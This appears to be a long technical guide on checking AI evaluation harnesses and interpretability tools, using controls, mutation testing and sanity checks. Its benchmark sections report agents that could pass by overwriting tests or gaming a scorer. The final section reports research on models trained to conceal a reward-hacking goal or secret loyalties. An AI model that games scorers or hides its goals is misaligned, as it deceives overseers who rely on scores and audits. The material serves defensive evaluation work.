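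That tolerance may have to be large. Suppose the entries of C are between 16 and 32, and the program stores them in bfloat16, where numbers of this size are 0.125 apart. Rounding changes each entry by at most 0.0625. But each entry of Cr is a sum of about 2,000 entries of C, whose rounding errors typically add up to about 1.6. If a tester set the tolerance at 8 to avoid false alarms, the guarantee would cover only entries that are off by more than 16. The test would still catch an entry that the program had replaced with a large negative number, but it could miss many smaller errors. The original guarantee holds when the calculation uses whole numbers small enough for the computer to add exactly, as in some quantized models.

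Freivalds' test also doesn't check whether the program multiplied the right matrices. A reimplemented model that rotates the wrong pairs of numbers could pass the test at every multiplication.

### How close a few relations come to an oracle

Most metamorphic relations have no such guarantee, so experiments have to show whether they are useful. Liu, Kuo, Towey and Chen (2014) found in *How Effectively Does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* that a small number of diverse relations detected faults about as well as an oracle, and that testers with only a little training could find enough suitable relations. This is encouraging for scoring code, which follows exact rules like the programs in the study. It is weaker evidence about tests of language models, where a changed answer may be legitimate and labelled tests have found more faults than metamorphic ones.

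Diversity matters because a wrong program can satisfy every relation a tester tries. A program that returns half the sine of x satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x, and so does one that always returns zero. A harness that marks every reply as correct satisfies all six relations in the table above, since five require something to stay the same and the other only forbids a fall. The relation that exposed the missing false positives was more demanding because it required the score to change. A similar relation for a harness requires the score to fall when correct replies are replaced with wrong ones.

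A judge that always chose the longer answer would pass both the swap test and the transitivity test. Real judges show a milder bias. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, judges preferred the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people preferred it in 60.2%. Longer answers also differ in content, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length. A tester could isolate it by padding the answer the judge rejected with a few sentences that contain no new information. If the judge then prefers that answer, length has probably influenced the verdict.

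## Test cases with planted answers

A harness that marks every reply as correct can satisfy all those relations, but a single reply known to be wrong would reveal the fault. Testers can build a few such cases, whose answers they know in advance, and run them through the same software.

Scientists call such cases controls. A positive control contains the thing the test measures and a negative control doesn't, so the test must detect it only in the positive control. For example, a laboratory that screens blood for a virus also tests a sample containing the virus and a sample of clean water.

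An agent evaluation needs at least three controls: the benchmark's reference solution must pass, an empty submission must fail, and a deliberately wrong answer must fail. The reference solution is a positive control, and researchers used such solutions to confirm the Math Verify fault. An empty submission exposes a scorer that passes everything. A wrong answer that looks like a real attempt can also expose a scorer that checks too little. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer tasks, gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route, where a scorer that checks only the places along the way will pass a driving route. An unrelated summary, submitted as the wrong answer, would probably have exposed the ROUGE-L bug.

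### The agent that did nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried an agent that returned only empty responses on tau-bench, a benchmark where agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

The empty agent did well because 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. A good agent refuses, which leaves the airline's database unchanged. The scorer only compares the final database with the expected one, so it can't distinguish an agent that looked up the rules and refused from one that never replied. An agent with no ability could therefore score 38%. Other agents' airline scores weren't necessarily 38 points too high, since a competent agent may have refused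 for the right reasons. Only 6% of the shop tasks have this problem.

Zhu and colleagues collected 17 widely used agent benchmarks and assessed ten of them in detail. They looked for two properties. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task only by having the ability in question, and any agent with that ability can solve it. It has outcome validity if the scorer reports success exactly when the agent has solved the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The errors went in both directions:

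| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could overwrite the tests | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Random tests varied the numbers but not their arrangement in memory | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The scorer ignored extra text, and a judge model accepted empty replies | Scores up to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites had changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

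A reference solution could have exposed the OSWorld fault, but only if someone had rerun it after the websites changed. None of the three basic controls would have exposed the fault in SWE-Lancer, because an agent had to tamper with the tests to exploit it. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but anyone could list the archive's contents and replace them without the password.

A deliberately wrong answer also has to contain a mistake that the tests might miss. SWE-bench Verified included a task on fitting curves to pairs of x and y values when some values are missing. In the test data, whenever one value in a pair was missing, the other was too. One agent's program removed the missing values from the x and y lists separately, and it passed because the lists still had the same length. If only one value in a pair had been missing, the program would have stopped with an error.

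### What the checklist changed

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. The task items include clearing out old data before each run, keeping the agent away from the answers and providing a program that solves every task. The outcome items include checking that a scorer handles words such as "not" and that an agent can't pass by listing every possible answer. The reporting items include reporting the results of trivial agents.

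Their detailed assessments show that developers provided positive controls more often than negative ones. Six of the ten benchmarks had a reference solution that could serve as an automatic solver. Only GAIA reported a result for anything like a trivial agent, which was a search engine.

The team measured the effect of the checklist on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in websites. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause when a guess about its contents is right. The scorer looked only for the command SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting that word anywhere in a request, even where the database would never execute it. This flaw had raised measured performance by 32.5 percentage points. In another attack, the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server. Agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the team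 suspected a bug, and found that agents could contact the server themselves. Success rates fell by 10% after the team blocked this shortcut.

Both faults made the agents look more dangerous than they were. The checklist's developers did this work themselves on one benchmark, so other teams may gain more or less from it. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to a new benchmark and identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap.

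A checklist can't cover every way people will use a scorer. Zhu and colleagues found no problem with how tau-bench resets its database between runs, but *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports a problem with the reset during scoring. To work out the expected result, the scoring function resets the database and carries out the reference solution, but it never restores the agent's version. This does no harm in tau-bench's own program, which uses the returned score and doesn't look at the database again. Chen's harness scored each episode separately after it had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that said goodbye without changing anything passed the database check.

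Chen repeated the recorded actions from 4,320 episodes on a clean database, and the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The error also distorted the comparison between models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 33.6 points and dropped from first place to third, while Qwen3.7-Plus lost 24.5 points and rose from second to first. (Its lead over the new second place was within the range of chance.)

### Why a score of zero needs a positive control

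Suppose a model scores zero on a test of breaking into servers. The model may lack the ability, or the practice server may never have started. Negative controls don't help tell these apart, because an empty submission scores zero in both cases, so the testers need to run something that ought to succeed.

A scripted solution is the easiest option. Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, comes with a program that solves all of them. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) admits a task only if its reference solution gets full marks on every hidden test. But a script that runs directly inside the sandbox may bypass the tools the model has to use, so it can pass even if the harness loses the model's commands on their way to the sandbox.

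The script should therefore take the same route as the model. *TEA-Bench-BR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can implement clinical rules, runs its reference solutions through the same path as the agents' work. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), where agents run experiments with scientific instruments, describes a reference solution that has to take its own readings and has no access to the hidden values. It came close enough to the right value in all 30 measurement tasks. A negative control that gave the best fixed answer without doing an experiment passed 4% of the time on average.

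A pair of controls can also show that a score depends on what it is meant to measure. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that a scripted perfect agent passed all 200 episodes. When the researchers put the same agent behind a module they had deliberately corrupted, it passed none of 15.

People can serve as a positive control too. For OSWorld 2.0, two people independently complete each task in the same environment. Unlike a script, they can notice an ambiguous instruction, but they might not use the interface through which the model sends its commands.

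Running an evaluation on a model that has already shown the ability being measured checks the whole setup, including the scaffold. Anthropic compared the less restricted version of Opus 5.5 with two other Claude models in its test of covert influence campaigns. If all three had scored zero, Anthropic would have had reason to suspect that the test was faulty.

One failure by a model that can do the task proves little about the test, because models often fail by chance. If the model normally succeeds on 60% of attempts, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, so ten failures point to a broken test. If it normally succeeds on 20%, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 11%, and testers need 21 attempts to bring it below 1%. For an ability that no model has yet shown, testers have to use a person or a script instead of a model.

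A scorer can pass a positive control and still reject other valid solutions if it accepts only the method that the reference solution uses. One of Chen's controls therefore submits an acceptable alternative spelling of a required answer. OSWorld 2.0 also runs several leading agents on each task to find solutions its developers hadn't thought of.

### Planting faults in the code

Testers can measure how well their tests detect faults by planting some. In mutation testing, they make many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a "greater than" in place of a "less than". The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them gives a different result on it than on the original program.

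The course notes *Lecture 2* use a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, a and b. If a < b it returns a, and otherwise it returns b. One mutant always returns b. A test with a = 2 and b = 1 doesn't kill it, because 1 is the right answer, but a test with a = 1 and b = 2 does. Another mutant replaces a < b with a ≤ b. No test can kill this one, because the change matters only when a and b are equal, and then either is the right answer. A mutant that behaves exactly like the original is called an equivalent mutant.

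The mutation score is the share of the other mutants that the tests kill:

mutation score = killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

If 5 of 50 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 36, the score is 36/45, or 80%. No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so people usually have to check the survivors, though language models can do part of this work. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that found 47% of the equivalent mutants, and 79% of those it labelled equivalent really were. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 96% and 95%.

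Testers can apply the method to an evaluation by altering the scorer and counting how many alterations its checks detect, or by altering the reference solution and counting how many of the resulting wrong answers the scorer rejects.

Chen planted faults in the scorer to test whether the checks would catch them. One faulty version passed every submission, and another ignored the database. Chen ran 21 altered versions in three test settings and could show that the change affected the scorer's behaviour in 57 cases. The checks caught 54 of these. Only the control that submits an episode with nothing accomplished could catch a scorer that always passes. All three misses involved a scorer that suppressed its own errors. The relevant check was meant to test what happened after an error, but no error reached it, so it recorded "not applicable". Chen designed both the faults and the checks, so the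 result is weak evidence of how many unexpected faults the checks would catch.

In *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026), agents add missing features to video games. Each reference solution has to pass the tests, and the unfinished game has to fail them because of the missing feature. La and colleagues also made 567 mutants by introducing faults into the reference solutions, and the scorer rejected 550 of them (97%). They consider this rate optimistic because they had used the same mutants to find and strengthen weak tests. The scorer rejected 65 of the 67 mutants with a fault in how players' computers share information, but tests of isolated parts missed 55 of those 65, which only full-game tests caught. Similarly, 42% of the agents' submissions that passed all the simpler tests failed a full-game test.

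Other benchmarks show how much a scorer can miss before its developers look for gaps. In *LoLBench* (2026), which tests agents on large software projects, the original tests caught 61% of 1,688 mutants. After the developers strengthened the tests, that figure rose to 96%. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) planted errors in computer tasks that involve several applications. The checks caught 11,928 errors and missed 5,929, about a third, though some of the missed errors may have been harmless.

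Even a perfect score depends on which faults the testers thought of. The hidden tests in TEA-Bench-BR caught all 1,955 mutants, including ones that assumed 30-day months or mishandled missing answers. But the developers had aimed the mutants and the tests at the same kinds of mistake, so the result doesn't show that the tests would catch others. When they generated new versions of the tasks, one of 1,969 mutants survived. It used a 30-day month, and none of the new dates exposed the difference.

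Coding agents can write the checks as well as the harness, but those checks need the same scrutiny. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) asked agents to write tests for 165 applications from their specifications. The best agent's tests detected only slightly more than half of the mutants (versions of the applications with deliberately introduced faults). Access to a working copy of the application didn't help, which suggests that the agents' main weakness was choosing what to test.

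### Whether artificial faults resemble real ones

A high mutation score is useful only if tests that kill mutants also catch real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real faults from five Java programs and created 230,000 mutants. They found that 73% of the real faults were coupled to mutants, meaning that tests able to kill those mutants could also expose the fault. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutation. The remaining 17% were not coupled to mutants, and Just and colleagues regard them as an inherent limit of the method.

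They also found that test suites that killed more mutants caught more real faults. But larger suites tend to do better at both because they contain more tests. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, compared suites of the same size and found only a weak correlation between the two. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so the rest mostly added noise to the score. Even so, the suites with the highest mutation scores caught significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size.

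Mutants are therefore more useful for improving a set of checks than for predicting how many real faults it will catch. Scores from different projects are also hard to compare. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), one score was 26% with mutants in code that no test ran, and 41% without them.

That work also concerns tests in which the fault changes the expected value too. Suppose a harness should give agents 60 minutes, and its test reads the limit from the harness's settings and checks that the agent stopped on time. If a mutant changes the setting to 6 minutes, the test checks against 6 minutes and passes. Writing "60" in the test would solve the problem.

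The surviving mutants can be more informative than the score. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, includes an instruction to list the five most alarming survivors and investigate the code around them first. Testers can also choose mutations to suit their purpose. Foster and colleagues planted privacy-related faults in Meta's apps and used those that existing tests missed to generate 571 new tests. A safety team could plant faults that have already occurred in other harnesses, such as a scorer that expects the "unknown" answers in fixed positions.

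Researchers have also adapted mutation testing to machine learning. According to *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026), DeepMutation alters training data, training programs or the trained network, while a later tool, DeepCrime, bases its alterations on faults that occurred in real projects. Both measure how well a set of test data detects faults in a model. The studies by Just and Papadakis used ordinary C and Java programs, so their figures may not apply to machine learning.

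### Estimating how many faults remain

A team that has found 25 faults in its harness can roughly estimate how many are left if two people reviewed the code separately. The estimate is based on the overlap between their lists. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from biologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

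Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests that they find about half of all faults. If 15 is half, there are 30 in all. The two lists contain 25 different faults, so about 5 remain. In general, if the reviewers find A and B faults with C in common, the estimate is

N = A × B / C

A small change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. With 8 faults in common, the estimated total is 37.5, with about 10 still to be found, while with 12 in common it is 25, with 2 still to be found. Software teams have used such estimates to decide when to stop inspecting a document, but *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) says that suitable results require at least four inspectors.

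The formula assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to find every fault. If the harness in the example also contained 20 silent faults that neither reviewer could have noticed, the reviewers' lists would not change. The estimate would still be 5 remaining faults, but the real number would be 25.

The estimate is also too low if some faults are merely harder to find than others. Let θ be the chance that a reviewer finds a particular fault, and suppose the two reviewers work independently and are equally skilled. Out of N faults, each finds N × E[θ] on average, and N × E[θ²] end up on both lists. Putting these averages into the formula gives

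estimate ≈ N × (E[θ])² / E[θ²]

E[θ²] equals (E[θ])² plus the variance of θ, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of joint failures. The fraction is therefore below 1 unless every fault is equally easy to find.

Suppose two reviewers independently check a harness with 20 easy faults, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 22 faults, and 16.6 are on both lists, mostly easy ones. The estimated total is 22 × 22 / 16.6, or about 29. Since the reviewers have found about 27 different faults, they would conclude that 2 remain, when the real number is about 33.

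*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for faults that differ in difficulty, reviewers who differ in skill, or both. No version can use the reviewers' lists to count faults that none of them could have found.

Two copies of the same language model would be a poor choice of reviewers, because they would probably notice the same faults and the estimate would be too low. If each found 20 faults and 19 were the same, the estimate would be 21 in total, all of which they had already found. The estimate will be too high if the reviewers divide the work, for example if one reads only the scoring code and the other reads mostly the sandbox code, because their lists will hardly overlap.

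Planted faults can take the place of the first reviewer's list. Suppose a team plants 20 faults, and a reviewer who doesn't know where they are finds 15 of them and 12 real ones. If the reviewer also found three quarters of the real faults, there were 16 in total and 4 are still undetected. This works only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones. The team will overestimate how many real faults remain if the planted ones are harder to find, and underestimate if they are easier. Andrews (2005) found that faults planted by hand seemed to be harder to detect than real faults, while automatically generated mutants were similar to real faults.

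## Checking interpretability tools

A tester can check a harness by planting a reply that is known to be wrong. Interpretability tools are harder to test this way because nobody knows in advance what they should find inside a trained model. A tool's code may contain a fault, or the code may work as intended and still produce a false explanation. For example, a tool might label a component "deception" when the component actually responds to quotation marks, which all the test passages contained. Coding faults are easier to catch because correct code must produce certain results whatever the model has learned.

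### What the tools take in and give out

A saliency map shows which parts of an input influenced an output. The tool takes an image classifier, a photograph and a possible label, such as "dog", and returns a heat map of the pixels. Many versions start from the gradient, the rate at which the score for "dog" changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter.

Activation patching tests which components of a model carry a piece of information. Activations are the numbers a model calculates while processing an input. A researcher might run a model on "The Colosseum is in" but replace one component's activations with those it produced for "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model then predicts "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably carries information about the landmark. The tool returns how much each component's replacement changes the prediction.

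A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a list of activations, x, as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a pattern and each z is the strength of that pattern in x. Researchers call the dictionary's entries latents. Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing x accurately while keeping most of the strengths at zero. In a typical setup, x has 2,304 numbers and the dictionary has 73,728 latents, of which about 160 are active at a time. A language model then labels each latent based on the texts that activate it most.

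Newer tools translate activations directly into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns the activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone.

### Exact checks on the code

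The simplest check is to replace a component's activations with the same activations, saved from an earlier run on the same prompt. The logits must stay the same, apart from rounding differences. This catches code that saves activations at one point in the model and inserts them at another. A similar check works for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE's reconstruction differs slightly from its input, but if the tester adds the difference back, the model receives the original activations and its logits must not change.

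A patching tool that never inserts anything would pass this check, so the tester also needs a change with a known effect. The tester can take two prompts with the same number of tokens and replace a layer's whole output for the first with its output for the second. Every later layer then receives the same input as it would for the second prompt, so the final logits must match those for the second prompt.

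Token order provides another check. In most language models, a token can affect only the calculations at its own position and later ones, so if patching the sixth token changes the logits at the fourth, the tool is faulty.

All these checks can pass while the researcher looks at the wrong token. If the tokenizer adds a special token at the start of the text, every other token moves one position later, and a tool that patches position 5 may consistently patch the token before the intended one. Printing the patched token next to each result would reveal this.

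For tools that use gradients, the tester can compare the gradient with a finite difference, which comes from changing the input slightly in both directions:

gradient ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

If f(x) = x³ and x = 2, the gradient is 12. With h = 0.01, the formula gives (8.120601 − 7.880599) / 0.02, or 12.0001, so a tool that returned 6 would be wrong. The tester should use a precise number format, because rounding in bfloat16 would often hide a small change in a logit and make the estimate zero.

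Some methods fail this check by design. Guided backpropagation, a way of making saliency maps, discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Its output isn't a gradient, so a mismatch doesn't show that the code is faulty.

Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching. If a is the original activation, a′ the replacement and g the gradient of the output with respect to a, then

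effect ≈ (a′ − a) × g

Patching 10,000 components one at a time takes 10,000 runs of the model. The approximation takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass to calculate the gradients. To check it, the tester patches a sample of components one at a time and compares the results with the approximation's estimates.

The estimate could differ from the real effect because the code has a fault, or because the estimate uses a straight line to approximate a curve. The tester can tell these apart by making the patch smaller. Suppose the output is a², and the patch changes a from 1 to 3. The real effect is 8 and the estimate is 4. If the patch goes only 1% of the way, to 1.02, the real effect is 0.0404 and the estimate is 0.04, so the two nearly agree. If the code had the wrong sign or took the gradient from the wrong layer, they would still disagree.

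The sample should include components that the fast method ranks low. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP\** that attribution patching can miss important components even when the code is correct. This happens when a component's attention is so concentrated on one token that small changes have almost no effect, or when positive and negative effects cancel out.

### Faults in published methods

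These checks don't cover the tool's training, where a fault can be harder to recognize. During SAE training, some latents stop activating and never recover. Anthropic tried to revive these dead latents with an extra training signal called ghost grads. *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports a bug that marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so all of them received the signal. When the team fixed the bug, it found that the bug had improved the training loss, which combines reconstruction error with a penalty on latent activity.

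Anthropic doesn't say how it found the bug. The loss was unlikely to raise suspicion, since developers usually look for bugs when results get worse. A self check could have caught the bug, because a latent that was active on the latest batch of data can't be dead.

People also had trouble reimplementing ghost grads. *A note on ghost grads* was written because its author had seen several implementations that seemed confused. Anthropic later left the technique out of its training recipe because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training.

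Published instructions can contain mistakes. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues first gave the range for an SAE's random starting weights in *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques* as −1/n to 1/n, where n is the number of activations in the input. They later corrected it to −1/√n to 1/√n. With 2,304 activations, the first formula makes the weights 48 times too small. Comparing two programs written from the original page wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

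Correct code can also give a misleading result. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. It averages gradients from many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average, so the list of concepts could be wrong even if every gradient passed a finite-difference check. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits each group separately and learns how much weight to give it, which mostly means discarding the groups that give poor results. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests, it more reliably found the intermediate values a model used in its reasoning.

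### Models and tools with random parts

A tool that explains what a model has learned should give a different result for a model that has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the top down, and making new saliency maps at each stage. Maps based on plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the higher layers became random, even though the classifier could no longer recognize anything. The guided backpropagation maps looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which a program can do without identifying the objects.

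Passing this test is only weak evidence that a map is right. A tool that returned a meaningless pattern calculated from the weights would pass, because the pattern would change with the weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and versions of the same models with random weights. For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 latents. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used each label to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated that latent. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

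On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The researchers also ran a control in which they replaced each token's input to the trained model with fresh random noise, so a repeated token had a different input each time. The control's scores were close to 0.5, which shows that the scoring method doesn't give every label a high score.

A random network transforms its input but preserves differences between words, so an SAE can still find a latent that responds to a particular word. In an untrained Pythia model, one latent responded to "trainers". That label is accurate and predicts the latent's activity well, but it can't describe something the model learned in training, because the model was never trained.

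Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in random models most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

The result became known as the "dead salmon" finding, after a study that cast doubt on brain scans. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several commenters accepted it but didn't think it counted for much against SAEs. In 2023, Anthropic had tried random weights on a one-layer model and found many latents that responded to a single token and others that made little sense. One commenter pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to label, and that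 all the sampled latents from random models seemed to be of this kind. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned, and they don't disagree with the commenters about SAEs themselves.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version they fixed the dictionary's patterns at random values. In another they fixed the encoder, the part that decides when each latent is active. A looser version let the patterns move during training but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two unrelated ones.)

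The looser version came close to the fully trained SAE on every measure. It scored 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 for how well labels predicted activity, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. An edit succeeds if, for example, it changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak in Paris.

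However, a pattern in the looser version can still learn a lot. It can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and 0.6 with a direction at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A similarity of 0.6 is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence that random patterns are as good as learned ones.

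The stricter versions are a better test, and the fully trained SAEs beat them on some measures. With fixed patterns or a fixed encoder, the SAE explained 58% or 60% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% after full training. For editing facts, the stricter versions scored about 0.57 to 0.63, and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. But at one setting, the SAE with fixed patterns and the fully trained one both scored 0.70 at detecting a concept from a single latent. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few are likely to match almost any concept by chance.

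### Scores that depend on small choices

Researchers also try to explain how a model performs a task by finding a circuit, a small set of components that they think does the work. They measure its faithfulness by switching off everything else and seeing how much of the model's performance remains:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

Here "circuit" is the performance with only the circuit working, and "nothing" is the performance with every component switched off.

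Researchers can switch a component off by setting its activations to zero, to their average over many prompts or to their values on a different prompt. They can also switch off whole components or only the connections between them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that such choices can change a circuit's faithfulness score a lot, and concluded that the score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit.

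The ablation method changes the task the circuit has to do. Suppose a circuit is meant to name the city where a landmark stands. If the researcher sets the other components to their average values over prompts about landmarks, they still carry the information that the answer should be a city. If the researcher sets them to zero, the circuit has to supply that information too.

The order of averaging can change a circuit's measured faithfulness. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, the circuit scores 3 and 1, and the score with every component disabled is zero. Averaging the scores first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the model, so the circuit's faithfulness is 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

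*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, deals with some of this by using a standard procedure. It replaces activations with those from a different prompt and tests circuits of many sizes. It reports one score that rewards high performance and another that rewards performance close to the full model's, so a circuit that outperforms the full model does well on the first but loses points on the second. The standard procedure makes methods easier to compare, but it doesn't prove that the procedure is right.

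Scores for SAEs have similar problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited measures from SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs. He scored one SAE five times with different random seeds. From the variation he calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be before the difference means anything:

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
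|---|---|---|
| Concept detection from five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy of written labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data where all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the tester switches off the latents most associated with gender. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off latents damages the classifier for one category, such as a profession, without damaging the classifiers for other categories.

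Chanin also scored SAEs repeatedly during training. More training should make an SAE better, so the metamorphic relation is that scores should rise as training goes on. With 500 latents switched off, the scores on both measures fell instead, and a researcher who trusted them would have preferred an untrained SAE.

Most of the other measures could distinguish very different SAEs but not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random seeds each. On several measures, a different variant ranked first with each seed. Only seven of 34 measures showed a difference between variants that was unlikely to be due to chance, and four of those measured only how well the SAE reconstructed activations.

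### Models with known workings

The surest way to test an interpretability tool is to run it on a model whose workings the tester already knows. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. For example, a program might calculate the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The tester knows which components compare letters and which calculate the fraction, so they can mark each of the tool's findings as right or wrong.

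Compiled models are unusually tidy because the compiler gives each component a separate function. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses training to produce more natural weights. The researchers choose a circuit and repeatedly swap activations between inputs while the model trains. They penalize the model if a swap inside the circuit doesn't have the intended effect, or if a swap outside it changes the answer.

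*MIB* tests interpretability methods on a model from *InterpBench* and four ordinary language models. Attribution patching and methods that learn which parts to switch off were best at finding circuits. For finding where a model stores a particular variable, a method that learned from labelled examples did best, and SAE latents were no better than the model's raw activations.

Researchers can also test SAEs without a model, by making artificial activations from patterns they have chosen. Korznikov and colleagues combined 3,200 random patterns in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the right dictionary size and number of active latents. When all patterns were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the patterns (one of the three found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%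 of the patterns.

When some patterns were much more common than others, as they probably are in language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation. But TopK found 43% of the patterns, while the others found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right patterns.

Chanin tested the measures on artificial activations with 16,384 known patterns, some of which could appear only when a related, more general pattern was present. He trained 35 SAEs and compared each measure's scores with how well the SAEs had recovered the patterns. He also included an SAE built from the true patterns as a positive control, and damaged SAEs as negative controls. Spurious correlation removal gave lower scores to better SAEs when the tester switched off many latents. He couldn't test two measures, the accuracy of written labels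 and the editing of facts, because they need real text or a real model.

### Models trained to hide something

Safety researchers often want to know whether a tool can reveal a goal that a model conceals. A circuit for counting letters can't test this, but researchers can train a model to have a concealed goal and ask auditors to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases. The model was trained on invented documents describing these biases, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal, using several methods that included SAEs. The fourth team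 could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

This experiment showed that an audit could succeed, but the teams combined several methods, so it is harder to tell what each tool contributed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison. It has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country, which the models don't admit to when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. Some tools gave useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately but didn't help the agent find more of the hidden behaviours. The agent did best with tools that used another model to write varied prompts for the target, and these tools don't examine the target's internals.

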